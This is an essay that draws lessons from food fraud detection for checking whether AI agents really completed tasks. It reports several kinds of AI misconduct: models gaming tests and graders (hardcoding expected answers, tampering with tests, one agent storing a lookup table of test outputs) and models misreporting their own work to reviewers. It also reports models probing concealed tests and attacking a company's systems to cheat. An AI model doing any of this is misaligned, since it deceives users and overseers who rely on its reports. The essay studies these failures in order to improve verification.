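# What food fraud detection teaches about checking that an AI achieved its goal

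## Food fraud and AI work that only looks finished

Food fraud means deceiving buyers, for gain, about what a food is, what it contains or where it comes from. One form is adulteration, in which a seller adds a cheaper substance to a food, or substitutes one for it, and sells the result as genuine. The practice is probably as old as the food trade, and the ancient Greeks had laws against adulterating cereals and fats. Food authentication is the science of checking whether a food is what its seller claims.

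People who give tasks to AI systems have a related problem. A program can pass its tests, or a report can read well, without doing the job the user wanted. Food scientists have long dealt with products that pass the obvious checks, and with cheats who learn to pass the less obvious ones. Whether their methods carry over to AI is debatable. A chemical test for syrup proves nothing about software, so each parallel needs its own evidence from AI systems.

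### What buyers cannot see

Lawmakers have not settled on one definition of food fraud. The United Nations' food agency, FAO (2026), says the lack of a standard definition is one reason nobody has a solid global estimate of fraud in fish. IFST's *Food Authenticity Testing Part 1* (2024), guidance from a British professional body for food scientists, gives a typical definition, a 2018 draft from the committees behind the Codex Alimentarius, the international food code. The draft covers deliberate substitution, dilution, counterfeiting and misrepresentation of food or its packaging, along with false or misleading statements for economic gain. Some of this is harmless to health, such as selling ordinary carrots as organic, but the melamine that fraudsters added to milk powder to raise its apparent protein content was a serious danger.

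Honey, olive oil and fish show why buyers rarely notice fraud. Schoder (2026) explains in *Honey Fraud as a Moving Analytical Target* that sugar syrup adds volume to honey while keeping its taste and texture acceptable. Low-grade olive oil can pass as extra virgin, the top grade, because most shoppers lack the trained palate of expert tasters. IFST still considers expert taste panels irreplaceable for judging premium oils. A diner who orders red snapper and gets tilapia sees a cooked fillet, without the head, skin and fins that would identify the species. FAO's *Something fishy about this fish* (2026) reports that fraud is especially common in restaurants and processed products.

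The motive for food fraud is the price gap between a product and a cheaper substitute. Producers who stretch honey or maple syrup with corn, rice or beet syrup cut their costs while customers keep paying for the pure product, according to *Economically Motivated Adulteration (Food Fraud)*, a page from the FDA, the US food regulator. Sellers get almost $10 more per kilogram for Atlantic salmon, nearly all of it farmed, when they label it as Pacific salmon, which is mostly wild.

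How often this happens is much less certain. FAO cites studies suggesting that 20% of the trade in fish and other aquatic products may involve some kind of fraud. There is no official figure, however, and testing in the United States covers less than 1% of imports. Schoder reports that official checks flagged from 3% of honey samples in the United States to 46% in a European survey, and attributes much of the spread to how authorities chose samples and set thresholds.

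### Credence goods

Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), extending Phillip Nelson's 1970 classification of goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives an example of each of Nelson's categories. Clothes are search goods, because a shopper can inspect them before paying, and wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. Honey mixed with syrup is harder to judge, since a family can finish a jar, enjoy it and buy another without learning about the syrup.

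The flavour of a jar sold as honey is an experience quality, but whether all of it is honey is a credence quality. Customers' satisfaction depends on the flavour, so it is poor evidence of authenticity.

Most of the economic literature concerns expert services rather than food. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, start from the everyday advice to ask for the old part when a mechanic replaces one in your car, then work out which kinds of cheating different checks prevent. If the customer cannot watch the repair and pays only if the car runs afterwards, the mechanic has to fix the car but can do a minor repair and bill for a major one. If the customer also asks for the old part, the mechanic can no longer bill for a replacement that never happened, but can still replace a sound part whenever the bigger job earns more. To prevent that too, the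 customer has to be able to recognise a defect in the old part.

There is some evidence for this worry. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention an estimate from a US Department of Transportation survey that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This suggests that customers may be sold less unnecessary treatment when they know as much as the seller.

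Food is simpler than car repair in one respect. A driver often does not know what the car needs, but someone buying honey knows what she wants and only lacks a way to tell whether she got it. AI work can have either problem. A user may know what a program should do but be unable to read the code, or may ask why a program is slow without knowing what a right answer would look like.

### AI agents, proxies and reward hacking

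An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a computer. To repair a program, for example, an agent might read and edit the files, run the program, look at the errors, try again, and report that it has finished.

Developers train such systems partly on scores. The system attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training makes behaviour like that of the high-scoring attempts more likely. Over many rounds this can produce real skill. But the training depends only on the score, which is usually a proxy, something easier to measure than what developers care about. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives three common examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automated checks on parts of a program) for working code.

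Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure of a task in a way its designers did not intend. In one early case, a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball while a human observer judged the result. The claw hovered in front of the ball, and to the observer this looked like a grasp. The attempt counted as a success although the ball had not moved, and training produced more attempts like it.

Rogero wrote the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI and so is not a neutral party. But most of the evidence in the review comes from other sources, including companies describing their own models' misconduct. Overall, reward hacking has become more elaborate as AI systems have become more capable. Agents write the expected answers to automated tests directly into their code, or tamper with the tests. Some agents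 reason explicitly in their working notes about how to fool the grader.

The reported rates can be very high. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one programming benchmark. The coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 records of a later Claude model working on another benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful cases the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

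Telling the model not to cheat doesn't reliably stop it. In a METR experiment from 2025, the rate of cheating was 80% with the original instructions and 70% with an added request not to reward hack. When the instructions asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%. When one way to cheat is blocked, agents often look for another. The most extreme case in the review dates from July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

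These numbers come from particular models on particular tests, so they don't measure how often ordinary jobs come back faked. The closest estimate in Rogero's review comes from the research group Transluce, which examined records of real coding sessions. It found high rates of exaggerating success and of weakening the processes meant to monitor or review the work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case, which is far below 80% but would still worry a buyer.

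The evidence does not clearly show whether reward hacking becomes more or less common as models improve. Cursor found that more capable models generally reward hack more, with OpenAI's GPT models as an exception. Results on the benchmark ImpossibleBench showed the same overall trend, but with Claude as the exception. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models reward hacked less. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

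Part of the disagreement may come from how hard the tasks are. The researcher Kunvar Thaman found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to reward hack on harder versions, and METR has seen something similar. If so, a more capable model would look more honest on a fixed set of problems because it can solve more of them, but it might look no better on harder ones.

### Three questions for any check

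A food test works when genuine food differs from fake food in a way that a laboratory can measure and a cheat cannot copy cheaply. To judge whether a similar check would work on AI, we can ask three questions about the difference it relies on.

1. Does success leave a sign that failure lacks?
2. Does forging the sign cost more than succeeding?
3. Does the checker obtain the sign independently of the party under check?

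The claw example fails the first question because, from where the observer was watching, a ball in the claw looked the same as a ball behind it, however carefully the observer looked. A view from the side might have shown the difference. Similarly, taste can't distinguish honey containing syrup from pure honey, so laboratories measure something else.

Nobody has a reason to make imitation honey that costs more than real honey. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to cost is probably how hard it is to find and carry out a way of faking the result, compared with doing the real work. If an agent can read the tests, writing the expected answers into the code is far easier than writing a program that works. If the task is beyond the agent's abilities, any forgery it can manage is easier than success. The finding that models resume reward hacking on harder tasks fits this well. It also means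 that the same check can be reliable for easy work and unreliable for hard work.

The mechanic's old part illustrates the third question, and shows that a good answer to one question does not guarantee good answers to the others. A real replacement leaves an old part behind, but the mechanic chooses which part to hand over, and a garage has plenty of worn ones. An agent's statement that all the tests passed is no better as evidence. Users get better evidence by running the tests themselves, provided that the agent could not alter the tests or learn their contents beforehand. An agent may still find a way to expose hidden tests. According to Rogero, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal a task's concealed tests.

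### Fraud, error and learned behaviour

The UK's Food Standards Agency lists the four criteria that the European Union's food fraud network uses to separate suspected fraud from ordinary non-compliance: a breach of EU food-chain law, intention, economic gain and deception of the customer. Many breaches are unintentional. The trade magazine Packaging World points out that adulteration in the wider legal sense, which includes contamination, often happens by accident.

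Laboratory tests on food can't show what anyone intended, and sometimes they don't even establish that something is wrong. IFST gives the example of an organic vegetable with an unusual ratio of two forms of nitrogen. The grower may have illegally used synthetic fertiliser, or a new seaweed-based fertiliser that the organic rules allow.

An AI system may also have learned a behaviour because it scored well. The simulated claw presumably had no concept of an observer to deceive. Rogero's review also describes a medical system that learned to identify pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had higher rates of the disease. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. It would be strange to call this fraud, but it isn't quite an honest mistake either, because the training had favoured the shortcut.

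Recent agents are harder to classify. Thaman found an explicit written rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes and took this to suggest that models often present their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Such a rationale therefore may not prove intent.

A check of the outcome can leave the cause of a failure open. Honey with syrup in it is not what the customer paid for, no matter who added the syrup or why, and a program that gives correct answers only to its own tests does not work. The cause matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to prosecute a supplier, warn one, or change how a model is trained.

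A method that detects accidental contamination this year should detect it next year, but a test for fraud can stop working because fraudsters change their recipes once they know what laboratories look for. An AI's learned behaviour can shift in a similar way without anybody planning it, because training strengthens whatever the measure failed to catch. In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, versions of the model o3 learned that what their grader would score highly differed from what their users or developers wanted. The later in training a version came from, the more it favoured the grader.

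## Judging by taste and judging by reading

Most checks begin with a person's judgement, as when a cook tastes the oil or a manager reads the report. Ordinary shoppers are poor judges of olive oil, but a trained panel's verdict has legal force. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Control systems for olive oil in the EU* (2026), tasting has been part of the EU's standards for virgin olive oils since 1991, and olive oil is the only food for which EU law explicitly requires it.

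### How a panel grades olive oil

Sellers may call an oil extra virgin only if it meets chemical limits and a taste standard. A panel of eight to twelve tasters, with a leader, judges the taste. Each glass carries a code instead of a brand and is coloured so that the look of the oil doesn't sway the tasters. The oil is served at 28 °C. Each taster works alone and marks the strength of any defects on a scale from 0 to 10. Defects include rancidity, which smells of stale fat, fustiness, which comes from olives that fermented before milling, and mustiness, which comes from mouldy olives. Tasters also score fruitiness, bitterness and pungency, which count in the oil's favour.

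The panel leader then takes the median score for each attribute. Extra virgin oil needs a median of zero for every defect and a median above zero for fruitiness. Virgin oil, one grade down, may have a median defect score of up to 3.5. Worse oil is called "lampante" and must be refined before it can be sold as food.

With eight tasters, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth scores. If three tasters notice rancidity, the median is zero and the oil keeps its grade, however strong they find it. If four notice it, the oil loses its grade. The rule protects producers from one or two eccentric tasters, but it also overrules a minority with a keener sense of smell.

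EU rules also cover the training and certification of tasters, who learn each defect from reference oils. Panels that want recognition from the International Olive Council, the intergovernmental body for the trade, must take proficiency tests in which many panels grade the same oils. The results show when a panel keeps missing a defect that the others find.

### What tasting catches and misses

Across the EU, olive oil met the requirements in 93% of laboratory analyses but only 68% of tasting assessments. Tasters therefore failed oils more than four times as often as chemists did. This is partly because olive oil deteriorates with heat and light, and a taster can notice the result while the chemical values are still within their limits. The auditors attribute about a third of the cases where oil did not match the grade on its label to deterioration. The rest had no identifiable cause.

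A test that fails more oils than another may be more sensitive, or it may be wrong more often. The auditors call tasting subjective, although it has the same legal value as a chemical analysis. Producers object that two panels can grade the same oil differently, and that an oil may have been sound when it left the bottling plant. A bottler who disagrees with a verdict can ask for two more assessments by other panels.

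Chemical tests also produce borderline results. The European Court of Auditors bought 28 olive oils in shops in four countries and had a laboratory and tasting panels test them. Two failed. One had a chemical value above its limit, and the tasters had placed it on the border between extra virgin and virgin. The laboratory concluded that it had oxidised, perhaps in poor storage, and belonged in the lampante category. The other contained too little of the natural compounds called sterols, but genuine oil from some olive varieties, such as Koroneiki, can fall below that limit. This result may therefore have been a false positive, in which a test flags a genuine sample as suspect.

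Tasters are much less useful for detecting a competent blend. Oil extracted from olive pulp with solvents, or oil from another plant, can be nearly tasteless after refining. Laboratories can detect these additions, and regulators have added chemical limits over the years to catch particular frauds. A tasting panel also doesn't establish where the olives grew. Even with access to paperwork, the auditors could not confirm the labelled origin of four of the 24 oils.

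### Checks that officials left incomplete

The audit examined how Belgium, Greece, Italy and Spain had checked olive oil since 2018. A full check on extra virgin oil covers 15 parameters. Officials may stop early only if they run the tests in a prescribed order and the oil fails one of them. None of the four countries followed that order, so each should have tested all 15 parameters every time. Only Spain did, yet all four had told the European Commission that their checks were complete. The Commission, which oversees the system, did not know that some countries were skipping tests.

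There were also too few checks. The rules require one for every 1,000 tonnes of oil marketed. Between 2018 and 2023, the EU as a whole reached the minimum for complete category checks only in 2018 and 2019. Spain did far fewer than required from 2020, and Greece fell short in every year except 2023. National authorities blamed the pandemic, poor harvests, staff shortages and the difficulty of organising tasting panels.

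In the same six years, 32% of checks found that an oil did not belong to its declared category, and 14% found a fault in the label. Inspectors deliberately pick risky products, so these rates can't be applied to all of Europe's olive oil. The auditors chose their 28 shop samples without a risk analysis and found two failures, but the sample is too small to estimate a failure rate for the whole market.

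Penalties also matter, because a cheat compares the cost of faking with the cost of the real thing. Greek fines don't depend on how much a seller gains by passing off lower-grade oil as extra virgin, and penalty procedures took 14 months there, compared with about five weeks in Italy.

A user who reads that an AI agent's work "passed all checks" is in much the same position as the Commission. She can't rely much on that statement until she knows which checks were run and who ran them.

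### When training targets the reviewer

Judging AI work by reading it is risky in a particular way, because developers have trained many models to produce outputs that people approve of. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings, so it may learn to exploit any weaknesses in the reviewers' judgment.

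Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two models that were small for the time. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithm problems. The researchers had slower ways to determine which answers were right. Several people had worked through the reading questions without a time limit, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

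They then asked people to judge 250 questions per task, with outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes for each program, and could write and run their own tests. None of them knew which version of the model had produced the work.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong work accepted, before and after |
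|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. On the reading task, the first group of reviewers was wrong 58.5% of the time, so they would have done better by tossing a coin than by reading the arguments. Reviewers weren't putting in less effort on programs, since they spent slightly longer on the later versions (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

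Before training, the reading model often defended a wrong answer badly, for example by arguing for A and then concluding B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more persuasive. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, typically three to five simple ones, which the programs passed. In one example, the reviewer caught a wrong program from the earlier model that passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed one from the trained model that passed only 26.8%.

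Some of this follows from the experiment's design. A pilot study had shown that reviewers wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest official tests. When they rewarded real correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the fault lay mainly in the measure they had first rewarded. The experiment covers two tasks, short time limits and models that are now very old, so its percentages are no guide to current systems.

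A recent case is similar, though the evidence is much thinner. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), a researcher who writes as peralice described testing Anthropic's newest public model on tasks that gave it an opportunity to cheat. The automatic graders flagged about 10% of attempts. After skimming those attempts and the model's explanations, which were persuasive, peralice first thought the graders had bugs. Comparing the explanations with the code showed that the model had misreported its own solutions. It gave numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the differences mattered. As peralice says, these are tentative results from a few days' work.

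### Judging research proposals

Reviewers can't run a research proposal to see whether it works, so they have to predict whether it will. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, which first required measuring how well people judge them. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months' and four years' experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements with a partner. The time allowed works out at about ten minutes per proposal.

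The researchers, working alone, agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence. Across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was 49%, so discussion was not enough by itself. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not help either. The 68% figure comes from only about 60 comparisons, but it suggests that people gained something from hearing each other's reasons.

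Talking can fix some disagreements more easily than others. In 17% of the recorded disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. But careful reading won't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21% that came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility.

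For the benchmark, the team kept 92 pairs where a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, which is narrowly better than chance. No other model was clearly better than chance. The 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. With so few pairs, luck can move a guesser's score by ten points in either direction, so the differences between models mean little.

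A low score on TASTE means disagreement with particular people, who might be wrong. The benchmark *TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026) avoids this problem by scoring results. It gave AI models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and measured efficiency by how much computing each needed to reach a given score. The model under test chose each experiment and interpreted the outcome, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

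The two results are compatible. In TasteVal, a bad idea produces a bad result and the model can try something else, whereas in TASTE the reviewer has to choose before anyone has run an experiment. Scoring by results gives better evidence when results are available, but it only works for problems that have a score, and the score can be a poor proxy.

### Can a client buy expertise it cannot judge?

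This question matters a great deal to people who hope to have AI systems do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Wentworth (2023) argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that the main obstacle would be the buyer's ignorance. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert cannot draw them, and the client does not understand why.

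Wentworth thinks real clients are often worse off, because they may never have found an actual expert. He quotes the investor and essayist Paul Graham, who observed that a person without taste can't recognise a good designer. Similarly, people who can't tell good alignment research from bad can't reliably train an AI to produce the good kind. They also won't notice that they have failed, so they can't use the ordinary remedy of trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He advises clients to learn more of the subject themselves, and expects even partial knowledge to help.

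A review below Wentworth's post accepts much of this but objects that he neglects the main reason for hope, which is that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argues, someone who had solved the alignment problem would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer thinks outsourcing might achieve something, provided people move one step at a time and guard against deception, which nobody yet knows how to do well enough.

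People often succeed in buying things they can't judge. Hardly any patient could assess a surgeon's technique, and most operations go well enough. But patients have help. Other doctors examine and license surgeons, hospitals keep records, and a badly botched operation tends to become obvious. Outsourcing goes wrong more often when failures stay hidden, as with the unnecessary car repairs that Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe.

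The olive oil buyer is closer to the patient. She doesn't need a trained palate, because she can rely on tasters whose skill somebody has tested. This slightly weakens Wentworth's conclusion, since a client may need a competent, independent judge more than personal expertise. His difficulty remains, because somebody still has to know which judges are competent. A client who knows the work can judge it quite strictly. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that led its own index of AI capabilities.

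The experiment by Wen and colleagues partly supports both sides. The official tests and the untimed readers established the right answers, so checking was possible, but not for those reviewers in three or ten minutes. Alignment research on systems much more capable than today's may have no equivalent of the 34 tests, and Wentworth expects that by the time such systems exist to test ideas on, it will probably be too late.

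### What panel methods would add to reviews of AI work

Blinding takes little effort, and some evidence suggests it would help AI reviewers. In the TASTE study, swapping the order of two proposals changed models' estimates of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite being instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average. Like the coloured glass, this removes information that should not affect the judgement.

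Blinding prevents human reviewers from judging work by who did it. In December 2025 the TASTE team entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Two proposals are too few to prove much, but the rankings did not reflect opinions about AI.

However, blinding does not protect reviewers from persuasive content. The reviewers in the RLHF experiment did not know which model they were judging, but the work itself still misled them.

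Adding more reviewers can make this worse. The median works when most tasters are more often right than wrong. After the reading model was trained on ratings of similar arguments, a single reviewer accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers. If nine reviewers each accepted wrong answers independently at that rate, a majority would accept a wrong answer about 83% of the time. At the 41.0% rate from before the training, a majority would accept one about 29% of the time. Real answers differ in how convincing they are, so the difference would be smaller for a real panel. But the weakness was widespread among the programming reviewers, 90% of whom made more errors after the model's training than before.

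Training the reviewers might do more. An organisation could slip work with known faults into its reviewers' queue and measure how many they miss, much as proficiency tests do for tasters. The faults would have to resemble those the current model makes. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' experiment, where nobody had intended the deception. Human reviewers might cope better than this software, but the result is a reason to doubt training that relies on artificial faults.

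People may also need to unlearn some of the ways they judge human experts. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that laypeople can use tone, confidence and crispness to judge whether a human expert is trustworthy. It lists whether similar signals exist for AI as an open research question. Training for approval would tend to make such signals unreliable, since a model can easily produce a confident tone.

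Taster training depends on reference oils whose defects experts have already agreed on. Reviewers of computer programs can similarly train on programs that slower, more thorough tests have shown to work or fail. Research proposals often have no agreed answer to train on. Training could help a panel misread fewer proposals and know more of the earlier work, but its members would still disagree about which techniques will succeed until somebody tries them.

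## Choosing what to measure

A persuasive report can win over a reviewer, but it can't change the reading on a laboratory instrument. Someone still has to choose what the instrument measures, and a bad choice can go unnoticed for years because it works well until a cheat exploits it. The best-known example in food is the Chinese milk scandal of 2008.

### How watered milk passed a protein test

Protein content often determines what milk is worth, as Hayes (2020) notes in *Measuring Protein Content in Food*. Protein is awkward to measure directly, so laboratories usually measure nitrogen, which all proteins contain. The standard method dates from 1883 and is named after the Danish chemist Johan Kjeldahl.

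1. A technician heats a weighed sample to between 360 and 410 °C in concentrated sulfuric acid. The acid breaks down the organic matter and turns its nitrogen into ammonium sulfate.
2. The technician adds a strong alkali, which releases the nitrogen as ammonia gas, then collects the gas and finds how much acid it neutralises. This gives the weight of nitrogen.
3. The technician multiplies that weight by 6.38. Milk protein is about 15.7% nitrogen, so each gram of nitrogen normally corresponds to 6.38 g of protein.

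The last step assumes that all the nitrogen came from protein, which is never quite true. Milk naturally contains 180 to 400 parts per million of urea, according to *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder*, and urea is nearly half nitrogen. This urea adds roughly 0.5 to 1.2 g per kilogram to the protein reading, an error small enough for buyers to accept.

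Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics and tableware, causes a much larger error because it is about 66.6% nitrogen. The calculation counts each gram of melamine as 4.25 g of protein, although melamine contains none.

If a kilogram of milk contains 32 g of protein, a kilogram of 70% milk and 30% water contains only 22.4 g, and a Kjeldahl test would reveal the 9.6 g shortfall. But each gram of melamine registers on the test as about 4.25 g of protein, so adding about 2.3 g brings the reading back to 32 g. Only about 3.2 g of melamine dissolves in a litre of water at room temperature, so a cheat who used melamine alone could hide a little over 40% water.

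*The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), a World Health Organization account of the scandal, reports that people added melamine, which causes kidney stones, to diluted raw milk at the stations that collected it from farms. The milk went into infant formula. By 1 December 2008 the Chinese health ministry had counted 294,000 affected children, of whom 51,900 had been hospitalized and six had died. The true number was probably higher, since many children with stones had no symptoms.

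The formula that families bought contained less melamine than the worked example suggests. Researchers collected 40 powders made by Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal, from children's homes and found a median of 1,900 mg per kilogram, enough to add about 8 g of false protein. Milk doctored as in the example would contain more than ten times as much melamine once dried. The milk collectors may have used less water, or their milk may have been mixed with unadulterated milk and other ingredients before packaging. Even so, Gossner and colleagues estimate that infants fed on the typical Sanlu powder took in 40 to 120 times the tolerable daily amount.

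The test's weakness was known. IFT, an American professional body for food scientists, traces one of the first reports of urea in animal feed to 1959. In 2007, after melamine in pet food had sickened hundreds of American cats and dogs, Scientific American wrote that the standard protein tests were easy to cheat and that the food industry had not yet switched to the alternatives. But in ChinaFile's *Food in China*, the food scientist Wang Shiping argues that neither farmers nor average technicians could have devised the fraud, because it required familiarity with the Kjeldahl method.

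In some ways this was a good check. Watering milk lowers its nitrogen, and buyers could test the milk without relying on the seller's word. It failed because melamine was much cheaper than the protein it imitated.

### What laboratories measure now

The Kjeldahl test survived the scandal, and other tests joined it.

| Test | What it measures | Effect of melamine |
|---|---|---|
| Kjeldahl | Nitrogen from protein and many other compounds | Raises the reading |
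| Kjeldahl after separating the protein | Nitrogen in the solids that form when a technician adds an acid | Small, since most melamine stays in the liquid |
| Dye binding | Three amino acids found in protein, to which a dye attaches | None |
| Amino acid analysis | The building blocks of protein, after a chemical breaks it apart | None |
| Melamine test | Melamine itself | Reveals it, but gives no protein figure |

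Each alternative has drawbacks. Separating the protein first makes the Kjeldahl test more specific, but Prepared Foods' *PROTEIN-BASED Food Ingredients* says laboratories seldom do it because it takes extra time, adds new sources of uncertainty and is difficult to automate. Dye binding is quicker, and American Laboratory's *Protein Testing Enters the 21st Century* argues that it removes much of the incentive to add melamine-like substances. That article promotes an instrument, but the chemistry supports the claim, since melamine lacks the three amino acids that the dye binds to. A cheat could still add cheap protein from a source other than milk.

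The old test also persists because of habit and law. Instrument Business Outlook's *Protein and Melamine Testing in Food* explains that it is cheap, reproducible and officially approved. In AOCS's *Melamine analysis at the forefront*, a director at the body that sets US standards for food ingredients says that trade rules on protein name specific methods, generally Kjeldahl, so changing them needs the agreement of many parties. Regulators found it easier to add limits for melamine, most commonly 1 mg per kilogram in infant food and 2.5 mg in other foods. Those limits do not cover other nitrogen-rich powders that could be used in the same way.

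### Tests that a coding agent can see

Software tests play a similar role to nitrogen measurements in milk. AI agents write more code than anyone can read, so developers increasingly judge whether a program works by the share of tests it passes.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far the pass rate can mislead. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). Each task had a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which the agent could run as often as it liked. The researchers also kept an average of 93 held-out tests per task, which the agent could not see while working.

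The visible tests check features one at a time. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The held-out tests combine the features, as a real user would, but check only what the specification requires. For every task, the researchers had a reference program that passed both sets of tests, so a perfect score was possible. They subtracted the held-out pass rate from the visible one and called the difference the reward hacking gap.

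Agents passed nearly all the visible tests with almost any model, but did much worse on the held-out tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points between the two under each of three procedures for choosing which draft to improve. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation, and some short tasks were hard too. The models in the study now have stronger successors, so the trend with length is more informative than the size of the gaps.

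The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The program it submitted recognised each test program and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler. A dairy that pays for milk by its nitrogen content makes the same mistake when it pays more for adulterated milk than for unadulterated milk that is a little thin.

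Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often the agent built each feature separately and the parts did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns that another part had created by joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, which stretches the term, since an inexperienced programmer might make the same mistake while trying hard. The gap between the two scores shows how much the visible score overstates the program's quality, but it doesn't show whether the agent cheated.

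The researchers tried to fix overly simple visible tests by showing the agent better ones, with mixed results. On a database task, adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Better tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but the simpler tests don't require it.

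Held-out tests also have gaps, because they cover only what their writers thought of. Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed every test in a respected suite of more than 900 programs, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's held-out tests. Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The respected suite contains only valid programs, so it did not test for this. Half of SpecBench's held-out tests for this task come from that same suite and were not really held out for this compiler, so 83.3% overstates how well it handles unseen tests.

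### Correct work that fails and passing work that nobody wants

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard benchmark for AI coding. Each of its 500 problems is a real fault that users reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to produce a fix. It never sees the tests, some of which check that the fault is gone, while others check that the rest of the program still works.

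OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, and three experts reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not mention. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked two others that the original programmer had repaired at the same time.

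These are false positives, like the genuine Koroneiki oil that falls below the legal limit for sterols. The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked out as most likely to have faults. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The Decoder, a technology news site, mistakenly reported it as applying to the whole benchmark.

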